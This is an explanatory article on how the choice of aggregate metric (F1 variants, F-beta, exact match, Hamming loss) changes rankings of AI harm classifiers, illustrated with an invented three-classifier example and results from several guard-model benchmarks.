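# How the Choice of Aggregate Metric Changes Conclusions About Harm Classifiers

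## What a harm classifier outputs and how its errors are counted

A harm classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that labels a message or another model's reply as harmful or not. Most harm classifiers cover several areas of harm, or domains, such as biology, cyberattack and self-harm, and give a separate yes-or-no output for each. Companies that offer chatbots run these classifiers on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. Depending on the result, the company may block the answer, send the request to a weaker model or refer it to a human reviewer.

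Every harm classifier makes mistakes, and people usually compare classifiers by summarizing those mistakes in a single number. Several such numbers are in common use, and they can rank the same classifiers differently, which is called a rank reversal. For example, three classifiers can process the same 10,000 messages, and each can score best on a different number calculated from the same predictions. This can happen even when the arithmetic is correct, because a classifier makes two kinds of errors, in domains of very different sizes, and every way of adding them up gives some errors more weight than others.

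### Scores, thresholds and labels

OpenAI's moderation service takes text, an image or both and returns the usual outputs: a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, a yes-or-no label for each category, and one overall yes-or-no field, `flagged`. The categories differ from the domains above. Three cover self-harm (general, stated intent and instructions), and none is specific to biology or cyberattack. A verdict like `flagged`, which is positive when at least one label is positive, is an any-harm decision. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, "not as an automatic blocking decision".

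What turns a score into a label is a threshold, the score at or above which the classifier flags the item. The mechanism is easy to see in Shieldstral, a fairly small classifier (3 billion parameters) that *Shieldstral* (2026) introduces. Its input is a piece of content plus a yes-or-no question about that content, for instance whether it promotes violence. An operator who cares about five domains asks five questions. The model never has to write out an answer. Instead the software takes two internal numbers, y for the word "yes" and n for the word "no", which set the odds of each word coming next, and computes the score

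s = e^y / (e^y + e^n)

s is 0.5 when y and n are equal, and about 0.73 when y is larger by 1. Shieldstral's threshold is 0.5, so it flags an item whenever "yes" is at least as likely as "no". That is a reasonable default, but it does not account for how bad a false positive or a false negative would be.

Some classifiers use other thresholds. In *NodeSyn* (2026), a project on synthetic test data, one guard model had a cut-off of 0.6, above which content counted as harmful. OpenAI does not disclose its own thresholds, and its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a definition and a test result for each category but no cut-offs. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted the scores of an image that the service had flagged for violence, with a violence score of about 0.35. This is a single anecdote,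 but if the user copied the numbers correctly, the threshold for violence on that occasion was well below one half. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so thresholds that developers set for themselves can become outdated.

Moving the threshold changes the errors without changing the model. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more innocent ones. The pair of error rates at a given threshold is called the operating point. Comparing classifiers by the labels they assign therefore always means comparing them at particular operating points, which someone may have chosen without much thought.

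Outsiders sometimes get only a classifier's label, without a score. When one of the safety classifiers on Anthropic's Claude models declines a request, the developer receives the name of a policy area, such as "cyber", "bio" or "general_harms", and a short explanation. The response format in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* has no field for a score. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guard models across eight domains. Microsoft's and Amazon's services gave them no scores, so they used labels throughout. They also saw no clear evidence that the word probabilities of open models are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the items scored 0.7, for example, are harmful. With labels alone, a tester can count errors but cannot tell how many there would be at another threshold.

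Some classifiers also take the policy as an input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that read a developer's written policy alongside the content and reason through the policy before giving a verdict. The developer can easily change what a domain covers by editing the policy, which also changes which verdicts count as errors.

### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

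For one label on one message there are four possible outcomes:

- A hit, or true positive (TP): the message is harmful and the classifier flags it.
- A miss, or false negative (FN): the message is harmful and the classifier lets it through.
- A false alarm, or false positive (FP): the message is harmless and the classifier flags it.
- A correct pass, or true negative (TN): the message is harmless and the classifier lets it through.

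When a classifier covers several domains, "harmless" means harmless in the domain being scored. If a request for help with malware triggers the biology label, it counts as a false alarm for biology, even if it is harmful in other ways.

Nearly everything else follows from these four counts.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of harmful items that the classifier flags |
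| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN), or 1 − recall | Share of harmful items that it misses |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of harmless items that it flags |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of flags that are right |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| Prevalence (π) | (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | Share of all items that are harmful |
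| Cost ratio (λ) | cost of one miss / cost of one false alarm | How many false alarms are as bad as one miss |

Anthropic reports that, on a set of synthetic exchanges, its classifier for nuclear conversations caught almost 95% of the harmful exchanges and flagged none of the harmless ones. On that set, its recall was therefore just under 0.95, its false-alarm rate was 0, its precision was 1 and its F1 was about 0.97.

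Recall means little without a measure of false alarms, because a classifier that flags everything has perfect recall. In the law domain of the tests by Kang and colleagues, Meta's LlamaGuard 2 had the highest recall of the 19 models, 86.6%, but an F1 of only 62.2 on a scale of 100. IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) had the highest F1, 80.2, with a recall of 74.3%. Precision, calculated from F1 and recall, was about 49% for LlamaGuard 2 and 87% for Granite Guardian. The test set pairs harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic. If the two groups are equal in number, flagging every item would give a precision of 50%. LlamaGuard 2 apparently had high recall in this domain because it flagged most items, harmful or not.

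F1 guards against this because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 has a plain average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. F1 does not count correct passes, so adding a million harmless messages that the classifier correctly lets through would leave it unchanged, while the false-alarm rate would fall almost to zero.

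Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the classifier:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 systems. Its test of incoming messages contains 100 messages in each of 11 harm domains plus 300 harmless ones, so prevalence is 1,100 out of 1,400, or 79%. On that mix, a classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% would have a precision of about 99%. If only 5% of messages were harmful, the same classifier would have a precision of 50%. *BELLS-O* reports the detection rate (recall) and the false-alarm rate separately, alongside speed and price. Waibl and colleagues refuse to merge the four into a composite score because, they argue, the right trade-off depends on the deployment and a composite hides which system suits a given one.

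Unlike the other quantities in the table, the cost ratio λ can't be calculated from error counts. Somebody has to decide whether a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms, or 1,000. That decision is often implicit. Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with a biology classifier so broad that it blocked almost all biology queries, which were handed to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That amounts to a high λ, though Anthropic didn't give it a number. In August 2026 the company announced that it had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and that biology handovers fell by about 85% in its own testing. Anthropic wanted to cut false alarms, but the 85% covers all biology handovers, warranted or not, so it is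 not a change in the false-alarm rate.

Errors also differ between domains, even within one company's product. When Anthropic's classifiers decline a request before any output, Anthropic charges the developer only if the request falls in a category where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, these categories included biology but not cyber. Anyone who wants a single figure for a whole classifier has to decide how to combine domains and how to weigh misses against false alarms.

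### Three classifiers and 10,000 messages

An invented example illustrates both decisions. A test set holds 10,000 messages, of which 20 are harmful in biology, 80 in cyber and 400 in self-harm. No message is harmful in more than one domain, so 500 messages are harmful in total. The overall prevalence is therefore 5%, but the prevalence for biology alone is 0.2%. Three classifiers, P, Q and R, label every message in all three domains.

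| Hits / misses / false alarms | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (20 harmful) | 8 / 12 / 2 | 16 / 4 / 4 | 19 / 1 / 181 |
| Cyber (80 harmful) | 56 / 24 / 16 | 64 / 16 / 16 | 76 / 4 / 124 |
| Self-harm (400 harmful) | 380 / 20 / 20 | 320 / 80 / 80 | 380 / 20 / 120 |
| All three labels | 444 / 56 / 38 | 400 / 100 / 100 | 475 / 25 / 425 |

P flags sparingly. It is excellent on self-harm, where it finds 380 of 400 harmful messages with only 20 false alarms, but poor on biology, where it misses more than half of the harmful messages. Q has 80% precision and 80% recall in every domain. R flags freely. It catches 95% of the harmful messages in each domain but raises 425 false alarms.

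R's biology label also shows that the same errors can look rare or common depending on the metric. R wrongly flags 181 of the 9,980 messages that are harmless in biology, a false-alarm rate of 1.8%. But it raises only 200 biology flags in total, and 19 of them are right, so its precision is 9.5%. A user with an innocent question is therefore unlikely to be flagged, but a reviewer who has to read all 200 flagged messages will find that most are false alarms.

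For a full F1 calculation, take P on biology. P raises 8 + 2 = 10 flags, of which 8 are right, so precision is 8/10 = 0.8. There are 8 + 12 = 20 harmful messages, of which it finds 8, so recall is 8/20 = 0.4. Then

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.64 / 1.2 ≈ 0.53

Calculating F1 from the counts gives the same answer: 2 × 8 / (2 × 8 + 12 + 2) = 16/30 ≈ 0.53. This is lower than the plain average of precision and recall, 0.6, because recall is low.

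Which classifier in the table is best depends on the metric. P has the highest micro-F1, which is F1 computed from the error counts pooled over all labels. Q has the highest macro-F1, which is the unweighted average of each label's F1. If misses are weighted heavily enough relative to false alarms, R has the lowest expected cost, which is the weighted sum of misses and false alarms divided by the number of messages.

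## The case for F1 averaged over harm domains

A big practical advantage of F1 is that it requires only a classifier's labels, not its scores. A metric that required scores would have excluded Microsoft's and Amazon's services from POLY-GUARD, so Kang and colleagues reported F1, recall and the false-alarm rate.

Another advantage of F1 is that it doesn't count correct passes. Most messages to a chatbot are harmless and easy to recognize as harmless, so a metric that counts correct passes makes almost every classifier look good. In the invented test set of 10,000 messages, a classifier that never raised a biology flag would have the right biology label on 99.8% of messages, but its F1 for biology would be 0. Real classifiers can fail this way too. *GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) tested 13 models on 40 safety datasets. One of these, ConvAbuse, has 853 conversations, 15% of them unsafe.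 Meta's original Llama Guard had an F1 of 0.000 on it, meaning it caught none of the unsafe conversations. A classifier that flags nothing would be right on about 85% of that dataset.

A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). For biology in the invented test set, that is 0.004. But F1 is a good defence against indiscriminate flagging only when harmful items are a fairly small share of the test set. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) used a test set in which 54.7% of the items were unsafe. Flagging every item would give an F1 of about 0.71, higher than 8 of the 14 guard models achieved. On POLY-GUARD's paired examples, flagging everything would score about 67 out of 100, while the best model on code generation scored 64.0.

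Some earlier papers on guard models reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over the levels of recall that different thresholds produce. Bassani and Sanchez rejected it, partly because it needs probabilities, which makes closed models harder to compare. That reason is sound, although they didn't test any closed commercial services. They also found that AUPRC overemphasizes precision at the expense of recall, but readers can't check this because their results table has no AUPRC figures. But AUPRC can hide low recall, because it doesn't depend on the threshold that the classifier actually uses. A classifier that ranks messages well can have an excellent AUPRC even if its threshold is so high that it misses half of the harmful ones, whereas those misses would lower its F1.

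### Micro, macro and weighted averages

When a classifier covers several domains, there are three common ways to get a single F1. Micro-F1 pools the errors first:

micro-F1 = 2 ΣTP / (2 ΣTP + ΣFN + ΣFP)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of the k domains:

macro-F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₖ) / k

Support-weighted F1 also averages the domain scores, but weights each one by its support, n, which is the number of harmful messages in that domain:

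weighted F1 = Σ nᵢF1ᵢ / Σ nᵢ

For classifier P in the invented example, micro-F1 is 888 / (888 + 56 + 38) ≈ 0.90. Macro-F1 is (0.53 + 0.74 + 0.95) / 3 ≈ 0.74, and weighted F1 is (20 × 0.53 + 80 × 0.74 + 400 × 0.95) / 500 ≈ 0.90.

| F1 | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Cyber | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Self-harm | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Micro-F1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
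| Macro-F1 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Support-weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The best argument for macro-F1 is that it reflects P's 12 missed biology messages much more than micro-F1 does. If P had caught all 12, its micro-F1 would have risen only from 0.90 to 0.92, but its macro-F1 would have risen from 0.74 to 0.88. Biology is the smallest domain in the example and may well be the most dangerous, and a buyer who looked only at micro-F1 would hardly notice that P is bad at it.

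A different weakness of weighted F1 is that false alarms barely affect it when they occur in a domain with few harmful messages. R raises 181 false alarms in biology, but biology's weight is only 20 out of 500. Micro-F1 is also a weighted average of the domain scores, but it weights each domain by its harmful messages plus its flags. Biology then has a weight of 220 out of 1,400 for R, which is one reason R does worse on micro-F1 than on weighted F1.

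The name "macro-F1" is also ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use it for two formulas. One is the average above, and the other is the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall, each taken over the domains. They showed that the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

Suppose a classifier flags almost nothing in biology, but its few flags are right, so its precision is 1 and its recall is close to 0. In cyber it flags almost everything, so its recall is 1 and its precision is close to 0. Its F1 is about 0 in both domains, so the first formula, which averages the domain F1 scores, gives about 0. The second formula, which computes F1 from average precision and average recall, gives about 0.5 because both averages are about 0.5. Another classifier with a precision and recall of 0.4 in both domains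 scores 0.4 under either formula, so it ranks higher than the first classifier under the first formula and lower under the second.

For P, Q and R, the second formula gives 0.75, 0.80 and 0.57, so the order doesn't change. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) defines macro-F1 by this formula, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) lists several other papers that use it. More broadly, *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (Bäumler, Blöcher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 publications that propose multi-label hate-speech classifiers and found that their evaluations were inconsistent.

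### What guard benchmarks average over

Guard benchmarks often publish an average F1, but it isn't always an average over harm domains. The GuardBench leaderboard ranks models by the unweighted mean of six F1 scores, one for English responses and five for prompts in English, German, French, Italian and Spanish. Bassani and Sanchez had a good reason not to use harm domains. There is no generally accepted list of categories of unsafe content, and several of their datasets don't provide categories, so they reduced all labels to safe or unsafe.

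IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* cites these averages as evidence that IBM's Granite Guardian models beat those of Nvidia and Meta. The averages are useful for a multilingual product but can mislead for one that works only in English. For example, Nvidia's Aegis Defensive averages 82.2 and MD-Judge averages 74.3, but MD-Judge scores higher on both English prompts (86.1 to 85.0) and English responses (85.9 to 78.7). None of these numbers shows how well a model detects harmful content about biology or self-harm.

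The company Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia on *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, whose headline score averages F1 over three datasets of prompts with equal weight. WildGuardTest contains synthetic and human-written examples, ToxicChat contains real user prompts, and XSTest includes safe prompts that sound dangerous. Equal weights keep ToxicChat, which supplies 70% of the prompts, from dominating the score, but they also make XSTest, with 6% of the prompts, account for a third of it. The company chose F1 because a model must catch unsafe content without too many false alarms to score well.

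POLY-GUARD (Kang et al.) gives each model 12 F1 scores, covering eight domains and some of their subdomains, and reports that many models' performance varied widely across risk categories. Meta's LlamaGuard 4, for example, scored 83.5 on cybersecurity but 5.3 on risks drawn from the EU AI Act. Averaging such scores can produce a misleading ranking. LlamaGuard 4's mean is about 46, which would place it below the much smaller LlamaGuard 3 (1B), whose mean is about 48. But LlamaGuard 3 (1B) scores between 46 and 52 in every column, with a precision of about 50%, roughly what flipping a coin would produce on a balanced test set.

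*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) averages F1 over types of harm. It tested more than 20 general-purpose language models as content moderators. One of its two tasks has 1,400 texts and 12 types of violation, and most of the unsafe texts contain more than one type. Insults appear in 575 texts and drug abuse in only 34. Dong and colleagues report both micro-F1 and macro-F1 to expose poor performance on rare violations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, had a micro-F1 of 0.79 and a macro-F1 of 0.54. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to models that handle common violations well and overlook rare ones.

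Part of the gap may come from F1 itself, however. Labelling every text as an insult would give an F1 of 0.58 for insults, while labelling every text as drug abuse would give 0.05 for drug abuse. A mediocre model can therefore score much lower on the rare type.

### Tables in which micro-F1 and macro-F1 disagree

In the same GMP task, Gemini 2.5 Flash beat GPT-4o mini on micro-F1 (0.774 to 0.770) but lost on macro-F1 (0.519 to 0.537). Both are general language models acting as classifiers, and the differences are small. Five of the 12 types have 34 to 44 examples each, so chance alone could easily move a macro-F1 by a point or more.

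Reversals also occur among dedicated guard models. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuardZoo, a benchmark with 32,460 conversations and 15 categories of harm. It reports tests of existing guard models and of a new system that routes each conversation to one or more specialized classifiers. The 2B and 9B versions of Google's ShieldGemma ranked in a different order depending on the average. A larger reversal appeared on data from sources that the models hadn't seen in training, where a fine-tuned ShieldGemma-9B was 6.5 points ahead of a system with a simple neural-network router on micro-F1 but 1.7 points behind it on macro-F1.

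| Test | Classifier | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMP | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.4 | 51.9 |
| GMP | GPT-4o mini | 77.0 | 53.7 |
| GuardZoo, no fine-tuning | ShieldGemma-2B | 48.5 | 39.9 |
| GuardZoo, no fine-tuning | ShieldGemma-9B | 48.4 | 40.8 |
| GuardZoo, unseen sources | ShieldGemma-9B, fine-tuned | 44.3 | 24.5 |
| GuardZoo, unseen sources | MLP router | 37.8 | 26.2 |

The choice of average can change which of two guard models looks better. In both GuardZoo comparisons that Mo and colleagues tabulate, some lower-ranked models switch order between micro-F1 and macro-F1, though the top model is the same under either average.

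Mo and colleagues calculate both category averages only on conversations that are truly unsafe, to separate the skill of naming the right category from the skill of telling safe from unsafe. As a result, a false alarm on a safe conversation affects neither average. In the invented example, suppose that all the false alarms fall on messages that are harmless in every domain. If a tester scored only the 500 harmful messages, R's 425 false alarms would not count, and its macro-F1 would rise from 0.52 to 0.97. Q would have 0.89 and P 0.79, so R would go from last place to first.

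Mo and colleagues publish a separate F1 for the any-harm decision to cover safe conversations, and it can give a very different ranking from category macro-F1. Without fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B scored higher than ShieldGemma-9B on the any-harm decision (80.2 versus 75.6) but lower on category macro-F1 (26.6 versus 40.8). Neither model had been trained on GuardZoo's categories, so some of this gap probably reflects how closely each model's own categories match them.

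### The price of a miss in F1

F1 implicitly sets a number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss, even though users don't have to choose one. That number depends on how good the classifier is.

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that if a classifier's scores are calibrated, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 that the classifier can reach. The reasoning is short. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FN + FP, is the number of harmful items plus the number of flags:

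F1 = 2TP / (harmful items + flags)

Suppose the classifier flags one more item, which has probability s of being harmful. On average, this adds 2s to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator. It raises F1 if 2s is greater than the current F1, so s must be greater than F1 / 2. The classifier should therefore flag items from the highest score to the lowest and stop when the next score is below half of the F1 it has reached.

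A threshold t implies a cost ratio λ. For an item exactly at the threshold, flagging it and letting it through should be equally bad. Flagging it causes a false alarm with probability 1 − t, and letting it through causes a miss with probability t. The two are equal when λt = 1 − t, so λ = (1 − t) / t. With t = F1 / 2, this becomes

λ = (2 − F1) / F1

If a classifier's best F1 is 0.8, the threshold that achieves it is 0.4, and a miss counts as much as 1.5 false alarms. If the best F1 is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, and a miss counts as much as 4 false alarms. This is a strange way to weigh errors, because how bad it is to miss a request for help with a biological weapon depends on what the user could do with the answer, not on the quality of the classifier. Lipton and colleagues contrast F1 with ordinary decisions in which we know how bad each error is, and the threshold depends only on that.

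The formula also gives the trade-off at any operating point, even if the scores aren't calibrated. P's F1 for biology is 0.533. It would rise to 0.581 if P caught one more harmful message, or fall to 0.516 if P instead raised one more false alarm. The gain is (2 − 0.533) / 0.533 = 2.75 times the loss. For self-harm, where P's F1 is 0.95, the ratio is only 1.1.

Macro-F1 also gives messages in different domains different weights. Catching one more biology message would raise P's macro-F1 about 36 times as much as catching one more self-harm message, mainly because there are so few biology messages. That ratio might be reasonable, but nobody chose it, and rare harms aren't always the worst. Among the GuardZoo examples with a single category, 259 involve animal abuse and 2,259 involve hate speech or harassment. If a classifier did equally well on both, one animal-abuse example would count about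 nine times as much as one hate-speech or harassment example.

The extreme case is a useless classifier that gives every item the same score. Lipton and colleagues proved that such a classifier maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything. They illustrated the danger with a task that involves labelling medical articles from a set of 26,853 labels. When a classifier has no useful information about the rare labels, the thresholds that maximize macro-F1 make it assign those labels very often.

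The same could happen to P if it lost all ability to recognize biology. Flagging no biology messages would give an F1 of 0 for that domain, and flagging all 10,000 would give 0.004. Switching from the first to the second would therefore raise macro-F1 very slightly while adding 9,980 false alarms. Micro-F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.08, so it is a much better guide than macro-F1 here.

F1 also measures the classifier and its threshold together. In an experiment on artificial data in *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015), the best possible F1 was 67.5%, but the best classifier reached only 58.0% until its threshold was tuned.

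Harsh and colleagues tested Qwen Guard, a guard model that can label an item as safe, unsafe or controversial. When they counted "controversial" as unsafe, its F1 was 75.6, the second best of 14. When they counted it as safe, its F1 was 61.3, which would have put it eighth. The model and its outputs were the same in both cases. A low F1 may therefore mean that a classifier is bad at recognizing harm, or only that its cut-off is in the wrong place for this metric.

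### F-beta and per-domain tables

Defenders of F1 have a ready answer to the complaint about prices. F1 is one member of a family called F-beta, in which a parameter β controls the importance of recall:

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β = 1 this is F1. A larger β makes misses more expensive, and a β below 1 makes them cheaper. *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) shows that, given the true probabilities, flagging everything above some threshold is still the best strategy for F-beta. By the same reasoning as before, that threshold is F_β / (1 + β²), and the implied cost ratio is

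λ = (1 + β² − F_β) / F_β

This helps somewhat. With β = 2, a miss counts as at least 4 false alarms, compared with at least 1 under F1. But the weight of a miss still depends on the quality of the classifier, and is 5.25 false alarms if the best F₂ is 0.8 and 11.5 if it is 0.4. An operator who wants a miss to count as 10 false alarms would need a β of about 2.8 for the better classifier and 1.8 for the worse one. An operator who knows the weight should be 10 could more simply multiply the misses by 10 and add the false alarms.

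The choice of β can also change which classifier ranks first. When β is 2, the macro-averaged scores in the invented example are 0.80 for Q, 0.70 for P and 0.66 for R. When β is 4, R comes first with 0.81, followed by Q with 0.80 and P with 0.69. Choosing β is therefore a judgement about how serious missed harms are compared with false alarms.

Another reply is to publish the F1 for every domain and let readers weigh them. This handles the problems of averaging well. A company worried about cyberattacks can look at the cybersecurity column in POLY-GUARD and ignore the rest, and readers who see LlamaGuard 4's 83.5 next to its 5.3 won't mistake it for a classifier that is mediocre in every domain. Per-domain tables would also have shown P's weakness in biology immediately.

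Each domain's F1 still weighs misses and false alarms equally, though. Two classifiers can have the same F1 in a domain when one misses a lot and the other raises many false alarms, and that difference may matter a great deal to an operator. The table therefore needs recall and the false-alarm rate as well. Artificial Analysis does something similar for its datasets by plotting recall against specificity, the share of safe content that a model lets through. It advises buyers that the right model depends on the consequences of each kind of error for them, and that for high-stakes uses, recall on the relevant harms matters more than the aggregate F1.

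## The case for scoring the whole set of labels at once

Micro-F1 and macro-F1 both add up errors label by label, so neither shows how often a classifier gets a message completely right. Exact match does, because it is the share of messages on which every label is right:

exact match = messages with every label right / all messages

Subset accuracy, which OpenAI calls multi-policy accuracy, gives no partial credit. A message with 11 of 12 labels right counts as wrong, just like one with all 12 wrong.

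The main argument for such a strict metric is that a moderation record is right only if the classifier applied every policy correctly. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the classifier flags the request for both cyber and self-harm. Blocking the request is right, but the user might also get a crisis line number, a second review team might open a case, and anyone who later checks why the company intervened will find a false reason in the record.

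Some guard models now name the specific rules that were broken. *AdaGuard* (2026) introduces one that does this by checking a log of an AI agent's actions against a user's own list of rules. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability by pairing 1,000 conversations with three policies each and asking models for the complete list of violated rules. The rules in the easiest policies stand alone. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, and the hardest level restates everything in invented terminology. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models, got the whole list right in 54.0% of cases at the easiest level, 35.3% at the middle level and 12.9% at the hardest.

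In one SafePyramid example, a safe-or-unsafe verdict would hide a classifier's mistake. A chatbot advises a user on using a named person's social media posts, which breaks a basic privacy rule. But the user has a deadline and an impatient editor, which triggers an exception. The exception waives the basic rule and requires the chatbot to tell the user to stop compiling data until lawyers approve, which the chatbot fails to do. A classifier that overlooked the exception would still correctly call the conversation unsafe, but it would name the wrong rule.

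### Why per-label accuracy looks so high

The usual alternative to exact match is Hamming loss, the share of all labels that are wrong:

Hamming loss = wrong labels / (messages × labels per message)

Per-label accuracy is one minus the Hamming loss. Unlike F1, it counts true negatives, so it looks high whenever most labels are negative, as Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues point out in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions* (2020). In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators judged 2.7% of a random sample of posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe. If each unsafe post broke one of 12 policies, a classifier that flagged nothing would get 99.8% of the labels right.

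Exact match solves only part of this problem. The same useless classifier would score 97.3% on exact match for those posts. Exact match removes the credit for the many easy negative labels on a harmful message, but a harmless message still gets full credit if the classifier doesn't flag it. Exact match is therefore most informative on test sets with plenty of harmful or borderline messages.

On such test sets, exact match also shows how quickly small error rates add up. If a classifier has 12 labels, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, then the chance that all 12 are right is

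0.95¹² ≈ 0.54

An error rate of 5% per label can leave a mistake in nearly half of the records. SafePyramid's policies average at least 20 rules. With 20 rules and independent errors, a model that is 97% accurate on each rule would get every rule right, which counts as an exact match, 54% of the time. At 90% accuracy, it would do so 12% of the time. GPT-5.5's results on SafePyramid's easiest and hardest levels are close to those figures. This is only a rough guide because the real errors are probably not independent, but a model with a very poor exact match can still be right about most individual rules.

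The same arithmetic makes exact match hard to compare between benchmarks. Adding a policy can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, even if the classifier handles the new policy as well as the old ones. Mistakes in the reference labels add up too. If each of 12 reference labels is right 98% of the time, a perfect classifier would score only about 78%. Such mistakes are hard to avoid. In the Bluesky study, two annotators labelled every post, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81, where 1 is perfect.

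### OpenAI's multi-policy evaluation

In October 2025, OpenAI used exact match to evaluate gpt-oss-safeguard, its models that classify content under a written policy. According to *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), each model received several policies at once, and an answer counted as accurate only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. OpenAI also reported F1 on two public datasets, its own 2022 moderation set and ToxicChat.

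| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

Two of the general-purpose models rank in opposite order on the two evaluations. gpt-5-thinking is far ahead of gpt-oss-120b on multi-policy accuracy (43.2% to 32.5%) but slightly behind it in F1 on the 2022 moderation set (79.8% to 80.4%).

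The metric alone doesn't explain this apparent rank reversal between exact match and F1. The multi-policy test used internal data, while the F1 scores come from public data, and the policies also differed. On ToxicChat, for which OpenAI wrote a short prompt adapted from some of its policies, gpt-5-thinking beats gpt-oss-120b by more than 4 F1 points. So even under F1, the ranking of the two models changes with the data and policy. To isolate the effect of the metric, OpenAI would have to publish both scores for the same predictions.

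The multi-policy scores also vary much more between models, spanning 20 points compared with about 4 for F1 on the 2022 set and 5 on ToxicChat. That could make exact match attractive for comparing strong classifiers, although some of the spread may come from harder data and some from the way per-label accuracies multiply under exact match. Fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b into gpt-oss-safeguard-120b raised multi-policy accuracy from 32.5% to 46.3%. If there were ten policies and the errors were independent, per-label accuracy would have risen only from about 89% to 93%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't tell how accurately the models apply a single policy.

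Exact match also requires a separate verdict for each policy, which many guard models don't provide. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, describe a guard model from the bank Capital One that shares its name with the one above and returns a verdict of violation or compliance for every policy. They still compared it with other models by F1 on a single verdict per message, because those models typically give only an overall verdict. SafePyramid makes the comparison possible by querying such models about one rule at a time and combining the answers into a list, but a policy with 20 rules then needs 20 queries.

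### Errors on the same message or on different ones

Exact match and Hamming loss can rank two classifiers differently on the same data. Suppose classifiers S and T each assign three labels to the same 100 messages. S gets all three labels wrong on 10 messages, T gets one label wrong on each of 20 messages, and neither makes any other errors. S scores better on exact match, with 90% of messages fully correct against 80% for T, but T has the lower Hamming loss because it gets 20 of the 300 labels wrong and S gets 30 wrong.

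| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | 30 | 20 |
| Messages with an error | 10 | 20 |
| Exact match | 90% | 80% |
| Hamming loss | 10% | 6.7% |

S is better on exact match and T is better on Hamming loss, and the two metrics are about as far apart here as they can get. With m labels, the share of messages with an error is at least the Hamming loss and at most m times the Hamming loss. S is at the lower limit because every message it gets wrong has all m labels wrong, and T is at the upper limit because it never gets more than one label wrong in a message.

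S is better if a reviewer has to redo the whole record whenever it contains an error, because it creates half as much work, but T is better if each wrong label does separate damage. Neither metric distinguishes misses from false alarms, though. The 10 messages S got wrong could be dangerous requests on which it missed all three harms, while T's 20 errors could all be false alarms.

Exact match weights errors oddly. The first wrong label on a message loses all credit for that message, and any further wrong labels on it don't change the score. If a message has only one wrong label, a miss counts the same as a false alarm. Under Hamming loss, the two always count the same.

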